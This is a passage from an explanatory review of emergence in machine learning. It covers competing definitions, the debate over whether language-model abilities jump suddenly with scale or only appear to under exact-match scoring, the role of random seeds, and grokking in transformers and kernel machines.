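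They also distinguish two ways such a description can arise. *Knowledge-out* emergence is typical of physics and chemistry, where many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. When enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, they form quartz, which generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or selected the atoms to do this. *Knowledge-in* emergence occurs in systems that adapt to a complicated environment, such as brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so the structure in a finished language model may have come from the training text.

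For a knowledge-in system, Krakauer and colleagues therefore don't accept outward behaviour as sufficient evidence of emergence. A researcher has to identify both the local mechanism and the simpler pattern it produces. Researchers can identify both in a flock of birds. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.

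They complain that AI researchers mostly skip this step and call an ability emergent because it appeared suddenly or because nobody explicitly trained for it. They think ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" describe nearly all of these cases well enough. Sudden improvement alone isn't emergence, since a program can also go from failing completely to working when its author adds the last missing loop.

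They don't rule out emergence in neural networks. Double descent doesn't persuade them, because it also occurs in linear regression, as in the example of the four thermometers. They are more impressed by then-unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed qualitatively at the peak of the double descent curve.

Krakauer and colleagues also discuss a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. This representation seems to be a shorter description, but they see only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves. Another study found something closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

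### The case for calling every ability emergent

CSET considers everything a network learns emergent because it uses a looser standard, under which behaviour is emergent if it is hard to tell from the parts how the whole will behave. A mechanic can explain a car by its parts and replace a broken part with an identical one, but a list of a model's billion parameters does not explain why it can write a story. CSET stresses that this makes prediction difficult, not impossible. It also admits that emergence in this sense is so common that the term is often of limited use.

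Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, draws on Bedau to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that nobody can derive a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and that the only way to discover them is to train the network and observe what it does. He thinks definitions based on size miss this. If researchers had built only large models, they would have had no small ones to compare them with, but the abilities would have arisen in the same way.

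Havlík also notes that training is sensitive to tiny changes in the starting weights. He cites a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can have the same effect as redrawing all of them. This is good evidence that nobody can foresee exactly which network a training run will produce. It is weaker evidence that nobody can foresee the network's abilities, because different networks can have the same abilities, as the two lamp networks do.

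Part of the disagreement is about how much people have already put into the model. CSET and Havlík call a language model's ability to translate emergent simply because nobody writes translation rules into it. But people do train the model to predict a great deal of text in both languages. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more this text already contains about the world, the weaker the claim of emergence.

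Havlík's argument doesn't single out neural networks. Nobody can read the accuracy of a random forest off one of its trees either.

### Four uses of the word in AI

AI researchers use "emergent" in at least four ways, and each of them also applies to some systems without a neural network.

| What "emergent" means | With neural networks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without being programmed | A language model's grammar | The bank's cut-off of three late payments |
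| Absent in small models and present in large ones | "Exclusive or", which takes two hidden units | "Exclusive or", which takes a tree with two levels of questions |
| Sudden during training | Induction heads | Grokking in kernel machines |
| Arising from interaction among several systems | Cooperation among AI agents | Pricing programs that keep prices high |

The term "emergent" is now most prominently used to compare small and large models. This use became prominent through a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which had more than 5,500 citations by McKenzie's count. CSET notes that the paper's formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, list suddenness and unpredictability as separate features of the claim, but other researchers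 often merge them. Krakauer and colleagues report that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with a discontinuous jump.

An ability can appear abruptly as a network grows and still be predictable. On "exclusive or", a network with one hidden unit gets at most three of the four input combinations right, while a network with two can get all four. Algebra is enough to work out in advance that the second unit makes this possible.

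Emergence from interaction is different because nobody can find it by examining one system alone. McKenzie describes a model that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out by hand on a checkerboard and published in 1971. Red and blue residents live on a grid with some empty squares. The only rule is that a resident moves to a nearby empty square if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even when residents want only 30% of their neighbours to be like them, and so would be content in a mixed area, the grid ends up highly segregated. McKenzie also mentions AgentVerse, a system in which several AI agents work together, where researchers saw cooperation and competition that nobody had programmed.

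### Three meanings of "non-linear"

A non-linear *function*, as defined earlier, can be easy to predict. For example, the lamp network is non-linear, but its four outputs fit in a small table.

A non-linear *response to scale* means that results don't grow in proportion to size, but they can still be predictable. A car's braking distance, for example, roughly quadruples when its speed doubles. The loss of language models also falls along a curve as developers scale them up, and CSET describes that curve as smooth and predictable.

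*Feedback* means that a system's output becomes part of its next input. A savings account with 2% interest follows the rule *x* → 1.02*x*. The rule is linear, although the balance rises along a curve. A 0.1% error in the opening balance makes every later forecast wrong by 0.1%.

Feedback combined with a non-linear function can behave very differently. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) again and again. Here are two starting values that differ by one in a million:

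| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

On average the gap doubles at each step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times larger and the forecast is useless. A forecast for step 100 would require knowing the starting value to about 30 decimal places. This sensitivity to the starting value is characteristic of *chaos*.

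Bedau names chaos as one source of weak emergence, but this rule has a shortcut, the formula *xₙ* = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x*₀), which gives the value at any step directly. The formula doesn't help if the starting value is slightly off. With the R pentomino, the starting pattern is known exactly, but there is no formula for its later states.

Replacing the 4 in the rule with 2.5 removes the chaos. The rule is still non-linear and has feedback, but every starting value between 0 and 1 now leads to 0.6, and small errors shrink. With 3.2, the number ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. As the multiplier rises, the length of this cycle doubles abruptly at 3, about 3.449 and about 3.544. McKenzie describes Mitchell Feigenbaum's discovery that the gaps between such thresholds shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669. Dividing the last gap by that number gives an estimate of the next gap,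 which correctly puts the next threshold at about 3.564.

### Sudden, unpredictable and uncontrollable

Water at normal pressure freezes suddenly but predictably at 0°C. Whether a change is sudden can also depend on how it is brought about. When water boils in a kettle, its density drops suddenly. McKenzie points out that a liquid can also turn into a gas without a jump in density if it goes through a suitable series of pressures and temperatures.

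"Unpredictable" can mean that prediction is impossible in principle, that it is impossible in practice, or only that nobody made the prediction. The Game of Life is an example of impossibility in principle. Conway proved that its patterns can carry out any computation. Because the halting problem is undecidable, it follows that no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Step 100 of the chaotic rule is unpredictable in practice because real instruments can't measure the starting value precisely enough.

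Superconductivity, by contrast, was merely unpredicted. McKenzie notes that experimenters discovered most new states of matter unexpectedly, even where theorists knew the laws that the particles obeyed. Theorists predicted a few, including topological insulators, before anyone observed them. A phenomenon that nobody can yet predict may therefore become predictable once somebody works out how to do it.

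A trained network is predictable in principle. Havlík notes that with fixed weights it should give the same output for the same input. Variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which developers add on purpose, and from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Someone can find out what a model will do with a particular prompt by running a copy, but in practice nobody can run it on every prompt people might type.

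Rates are often easier to predict than single cases. The chaotic rule gives a value below 0.1 about 20% of the time from almost any starting value, although nobody can predict whether step 100 will be one of those times. Similarly, a tester can estimate how often a model gets invoices wrong without knowing which ones, if the test invoices resemble the real ones.

Whether a system can be controlled is also a separate question from whether it is predictable or non-linear. Tide tables are reliable years ahead, but nobody can stop the tide. A thermostat that switches a heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C is non-linear, because the heater gives either full heat or none, and it works by feedback. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer, so the feedback reduces errors, whereas in the chaotic rule it magnifies them.

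A person can control even the chaotic rule by adjusting *x* slightly after each step. When *x* is exactly 0.75, the next value is also 0.75. If *x* drifts to 0.751, the next value is about 0.748, and adding 0.002 brings it back. Someone who can see every value and correct it immediately can hold *x* near 0.75 indefinitely, even if they can't forecast where it would be after twenty steps without corrections.

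## Whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow

In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared rather suddenly in larger ones. A year later, another group argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Later experiments support part of each position and show that luck in training matters more than either group had allowed for.

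### The original evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Working mostly from published results, they took families of models with similar designs but different sizes and plotted each family's test scores against the computation used in training. In the main set of tests, the prompt usually contained a few solved examples. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed close to chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance.

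Arithmetic is the best-known case. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores stayed near zero until 13 billion parameters and then rose. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On three-digit addition alone, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80% (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*).

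In another test, Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was at fault and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

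Newer models have superseded all of these, and the sizes at which the jumps occurred varied from model to model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, at more than twice that size, did not. LLaMA-13B, released in 2023 with 13 billion parameters, did better than the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Its developers had trained it on more text, which they had also filtered better. The figure of 13 billion for arithmetic therefore applies to GPT-3 and is little guide to how large a model has to be to add.

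Deciding what counted as a jump also took judgement, because "near random" has no exact definition. Two of the researchers therefore sorted 210 tasks by hand from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests written by many researchers. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task produced jumps. Mathematical tasks produced them relatively rarely, although some of the first examples came from arithmetic.

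### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues begin their counterargument with the loss on a single token. In many experiments this loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and they use a simple formula to illustrate it:

loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^*α*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. This loss is −log *p*, so the probability of the correct token is

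*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*),

which rises smoothly towards 1.

Many tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If the answer has *L* tokens and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting every token right is *p*^*L*. The chances for a ten-token answer are as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
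|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% is the largest improvement in the first column, but it adds only 11 percentage points to the test score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49.

Small test sets make the effect stronger. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time answers about one question in 1,000 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, there is a 91% chance that it gets none right and scores zero. Gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look sudden. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady rise over that range would show up as a single step.

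The same arithmetic applies to models that aren't neural networks. If the bank judged its loan model by whether it got ten applicants in a row right, the table would also apply to logistic regression.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. If a model that gets one digit wrong tends to get the others wrong too, requiring a perfect answer distorts the score less than the formula suggests. The second is that accuracy per token improves smoothly on the particular task. The smooth curves that researchers usually plot are averages over all kinds of text, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that an average can change smoothly even when its parts do not. If arithmetic made up one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens suddenly dropped from 5 to 0.1, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0005,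 which would be hard to notice. Researchers therefore have to check each task separately to see whether progress on it is smooth.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues ran this check on arithmetic. They gave four GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *p*^*L* predicts.

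A rough calculation with GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition supports the same conclusion. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a large improvement, but without an obvious jump, given that the last model is 13 times the size of the one before.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions this argument. It notes that the chart with the extra test questions has a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look modest. It also objects to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 may be only one token away from that but is wrong by 7,000.

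Schaeffer and colleagues examined which scoring methods produced jumps on BIG-Bench. In Wei's hand-made list, jumps occurred under only four of the 39 main methods, and more than 92% of them occurred under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If jumps reflected a change in the models, one would expect them to appear under many scoring methods. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few may look like jumps by chance.

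They then took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. The jumps disappeared. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic results because, according to the survey, there were only three such tasks, and one of them hadn't shown a jump under the original scoring either.

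Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

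These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but they can't establish whether it created every reported one. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the effect exists only because of the choice of metric. He and his coauthors were more careful in the paper, where they wrote explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

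Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this in their 2022 paper, where they warned that exact match can make a series of small improvements look like a jump. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answer, and found that it improved as small models grew, even while accuracy stayed close to chance. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, partly because some jumps remained when they gave partial credit, and partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Choosing one of four options doesn't require ten correct tokens in a row, so the *p*^*L* formula can't explain a jump there.

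For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues instead attribute apparent jumps in ability to scoring that gives a full point if the model's top option is correct and nothing otherwise. But a smoother score can improve without the model knowing more. Suppose a model knows nothing and puts 70% on one of four options at random, with 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. A model that knows just as little but gives every option 25% scores 0.75. If models gradually become less overconfident as they grow, their Brier scores will improve smoothly even if they learn nothing about the subject.

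In three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss for both correct and incorrect options fell as size increased among the smaller models, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at about the same point.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took this problem into account in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then it began to climb. The probability of the correct option followed the same pattern. The Brier score had been improving earlier, but until that point it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options the same probability.

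The bend came at about the same loss for all three model sizes. This helps explain why a small model trained on a lot of text can overtake a larger one, as LLaMA-13B did. The value of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenization used for these models. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results support the claim that some abilities are absent below a certain point more strongly than the claim that they arrive all at once.

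### Whether the smooth measure is the one that matters

Wei replies in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often the right measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for an answer that is only close to 38. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps increases gradually with training, but the share of successful attempts rises sharply once the athlete can jump about a metre. Long chains of reasoning are similar, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

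Jumps in exact-match scores are worth taking seriously because a business that can't use a program until 90% of its output is correct will experience a sudden change, even if accuracy per token improved gradually. But the change can still be predicted. If someone can forecast that accuracy per token will rise from 80% to 95%, they can also forecast that exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers will rise from about 11% to 60%, assuming errors are independent.

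Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. His team had seen the loss improve steadily among small models but couldn't tell from this at what size accuracy would rise sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer's group doesn't explain how to tell in advance which measures will jump, or when. The group chose edit distance after the jumps were known. A smooth measure is easy to find for addition because the answer is a row of digits. But Windows on Theory argues that, for a task such as finding a mathematical proof, people may not know how to divide the work into simpler parts until someone has solved it.

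Researchers have since developed better forecasting methods, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2023. It still applies to abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Same size, different luck

Both sides had mostly compared one model of each size. For one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

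At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, others had almost completely failed, and few were in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures.

Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 0%, and that at four increasing sizes the share of successes is 5%, 30%, 60% and 95%. The average score is then 4.5%, 27%, 54% and 85.5%, a fairly steady climb. A developer who trains only one network of each size never sees these averages. About 79% of such developers would see a single jump from 0% to 90%, some at the second size and others at the third or fourth. Most of the rest would see the score rise, fall and then recover.

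Scoring doesn't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure, and the networks still formed two groups.

The smallest networks never succeeded, whatever the seed, and successful ones appeared abruptly once the networks were large enough. The lamp network similarly needs at least two hidden units, and its success also depends on its random starting values. Each additional unit makes it less likely that all of them get stuck at zero.

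Repeating the experiment with a large language model would cost far too much, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored almost 0% and others scored 25% or more. Guessing would score about 25%, so the copies near 0% weren't giving valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The split was therefore mostly due to whether a copy had learned the format of the test, and only partly due to differences in knowledge. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model reliably scored about 25% or more.

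A third experiment tested grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main verb's "does" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules. Transformers with three layers mostly scored about 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. A larger model can do worse than a smaller one trained on the same data just because of its random seed.

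### What is left of the dispute

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* appeared in its final version in 2026. Contrary to Schaeffer's group, it shows that some jumps are real changes in what a network has learned and remain even with a smoother score. It also challenges the 2022 account by showing that the size at which one family of models jumps may be partly due to chance, since a smaller model might have learned the same task with a different random seed.

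They also change how abilities should be forecast. There may be no definite answer, before training, to whether a model with 10 billion parameters will be able to do a task of this kind. Forecasters can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed, and how well a successful model would do.

These experiments used small networks, artificial tasks or a partly reset model, so they don't show how often the jumps reported in 2022 were due to luck. Testing that directly would have meant training GPT-3 at full size with many different seeds, such as 80, which nobody did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study in which Sun and Wang analysed two collections of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve tests. But those models differed in design and training data as well as in luck. If each had gained an ability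 suddenly but at a different size, the average would still have risen gradually.

Barez and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Some of the clearest exceptions appear while a single model trains, where size can't be the cause. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contained three solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B got 81% of such questions right at one point, 0% after another 20 billion tokens, and 81.7% after 20 billion more. Such swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from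 Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, traces sudden gains during training to the moment when a model learns the attention patterns a task requires.

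## Sudden learning during training, with and without neural networks

Another sudden change during training is *grokking*, in which a model starts to succeed on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training cases perfectly. Researchers first studied it in neural networks, but a kernel machine can do it too, so this kind of sudden learning doesn't require a neural network.

### Filling in a table

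Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave the effect its name after seeing it in networks that were learning modular arithmetic. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit called the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 is 2 more than 5. Here is the addition table for that modulus, with five answers missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
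|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

The 20 visible answers are the training data and the question marks are the test. Memorising the 20 answers doesn't help with the other five. Copying from similar cases is even worse than guessing. For example, the sums that share a number with 1 + 1 have the answers 0, 1, 3 and 4, but never 2, because each answer appears only once in any row or column. A person would soon spot the pattern, but the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, and nothing in its input shows that 3 comes after 2.

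Power and colleagues used a modulus of 97 and a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings. In their main example, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it had barely started to improve on the other half, and it needed close to a million steps to get that half right. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, which is a form of double descent.

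The delay was longest when there was only just enough training data. In one task, with about 25–30% of the table used for training, each percentage point less data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the training and test scores rose more or less together. For the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, however, the network memorised its training examples but never generalised in the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95% of the table.

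### Gradual progress behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and started to answer the rest correctly after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network had learned to add by turning around a circle. On a clock face with five hours, 3 is three fifths of a full turn and 4 is four fifths. Together they make seven fifths, and the hand ends up pointing at 2. The network stored each number as the sine and cosine of an angle and combined them with school trigonometry, such as

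cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*.

It then gave each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where the sum runs over five values of *k*, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would hardly separate right from wrong. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is too small by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. With all five frequencies, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

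To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harming performance.

They could then go back through the training run and measure how far this method had developed at each point. One measure, *restricted loss*, keeps only the five frequencies and asks how well the network would do with those alone. The other, *excluded loss*, removes the five and asks how well the network still does on its training data, which shows how much it relies on memorised answers. The run had three phases:

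- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised its training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the circular method gradually took shape. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded away and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The last phase depended on *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than the circular method does, so once that method worked, weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. These networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity. But Power's division network grokked without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking.

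*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case of hidden progress. Some networks had trained on so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the wave patterns from these networks and used the patterns to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right.

A measure designed for one network may not suit another, even on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead a network to add in a qualitatively different way.

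### Sudden gains in language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for sudden learning in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The researchers used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without the final 9. A model counted as having learned to complete the sequence once it gave 9 the highest probability as the next token.

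Some of the smaller models never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, but at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump. The same pattern appeared in three other tests: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

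At the time of the jump, some attention heads inside the models went from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. In the repetition test, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another learned to find the token to copy, and the model needed both.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last saved copy without the ability and ran the prompt through it again, replacing the attention weights of 16 heads with those from the next copy and leaving all the parameters unchanged. This recovered most of the missing probability. The earlier model could already do nearly everything else the task required, and mainly lacked the right attention weights. But the researchers had chosen the 16 heads because replacing them individually helped the most, and the two copies were close together in training, so the test doesn't show that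 the ability was there much earlier.

Each result also concerns a single prompt. A model learned to handle different prompts of the same kind at different times, so its average score over many prompts would rise less abruptly. The important heads for different prompts overlapped only partly, but nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

### Why sparse patterns are hard to find

An attention pattern is *sparse* if only a few of the available tokens matter. To study how networks find such patterns, the same researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known answer. One task works like a larger version of the hallway lamp. There are 16 switches, and three of them control a lamp, so that flipping any one of the three turns it on or off. The network sees the positions of all 16 and has to predict the lamp. (In the experiment there were 16 lamps, each with its own three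 switches.)

Someone who watches only two of the three relevant switches can do no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be up or down. Finding part of the pattern therefore hardly lowers the loss, so gradient descent has very little signal to learn from. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned the pattern for another lamp.

The number of possible patterns also matters. There are 560 ways to choose three switches out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. The networks had the most trouble when about half the switches mattered. With 32 switches, there are about 600 million ways to choose half of them, and networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each lamp depended on a single switch or on all 32.

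Longer inputs made even simple patterns hard to find. In another task, the colour of each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. If attention starts out evenly spread across the row, the three relevant cells get less than 1% of it. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the right cells, learning began after about 100 steps. With the same kind of help, networks solved the switch task almost immediately, so the slow part was learning which inputs to attend to.

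Adding attention heads sped up learning on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads have a better chance of finding the pattern. This would also explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier, though the evidence so far comes from simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. How hard a task is also depends on the kind of network. MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed links between positions instead of using attention, learned the switch task about ten times as fast but did worse on the coloured cells.

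These jumps differ from grokking because the training loss drops suddenly. Grokking in the original sense is hard to look for in language models, because they train on most of their text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that the definition has to change for this reason. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) adapted the definition to account for which key phrases had already appeared in a model's training, and found delayed generalisation in five areas of grammar.

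### A kernel machine that groks

All the models so far were neural networks trained by gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used neither a neural network nor gradient descent. They trained a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly fits a kernel machine and adjusts its measure of similarity, on modular arithmetic.

Each input is a row of zeros with two ones, which mark the two numbers. With a modulus of 3, the pair 1 and 2 becomes 010 001. The similarity of two inputs *x* and *z* is

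*K*(*x*, *z*) = (Σ *Mᵢⱼ xᵢ zⱼ*)²,

where *M* is a table of weights that says how much each position in one input counts when compared with each position in the other. At the start, every position counts only when compared with itself. Two sums then have a similarity of 1 if they share one number in the same place and 0 if they share none. The method repeats three steps:

1. It fits a kernel machine to the training sums with the current *M*. This means solving a set of linear equations, which gives a model with no training error at all.
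2. It measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to each position of the input. For every pair of positions *i* and *j*, it multiplies the two slopes and averages the result over the training data: *Gᵢⱼ* = average of (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*)(∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*), added up over the outputs.
3. It replaces *M* with the matrix square root of *G* and starts again.

Suppose, for example, that the fitted model is *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both slopes are 1 everywhere, so all four entries of *G* are 1. After the square root, the new similarity is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂)²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)², which depends only on the two sums. The method therefore treats the inputs (2, 3) and (1, 4) as the same, though it distinguished them before. The slopes it uses describe how the output varies with the input, and it does not use gradient descent on a loss to adjust parameters.

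Mallinar and colleagues ran 30 rounds with a modulus of 61. The training loss was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, the test loss hardly moved and accuracy stayed near zero, as one would expect when similar sums have different answers. Then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. They also checked the loss on the correct answer alone, in case averaging over the 61 possible answers had hidden an improvement, and it followed the same curve.

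Meanwhile *M* had been changing steadily. The part linking the first number to the second developed stripes of nearly equal entries. Each entry came to depend only on the sum of the two numbers, or only on their difference, counted around the circle. One progress measure tracked how uniform the stripes were, and the other how closely *M* resembled its final version. Both improved gradually while the test scores stayed flat.

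Random striped features were also enough for an ordinary kernel machine to learn modular arithmetic without any rounds of feature learning. Neural networks developed the same stripes when they grokked, and they learned faster when given striped features at the start. With 17.5% of the table as training data, networks given these features reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes, while networks without them hadn't reached it after 3,000. Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable stripes and the complete table carries out the same circular method that Nanda's team found in a transformer.

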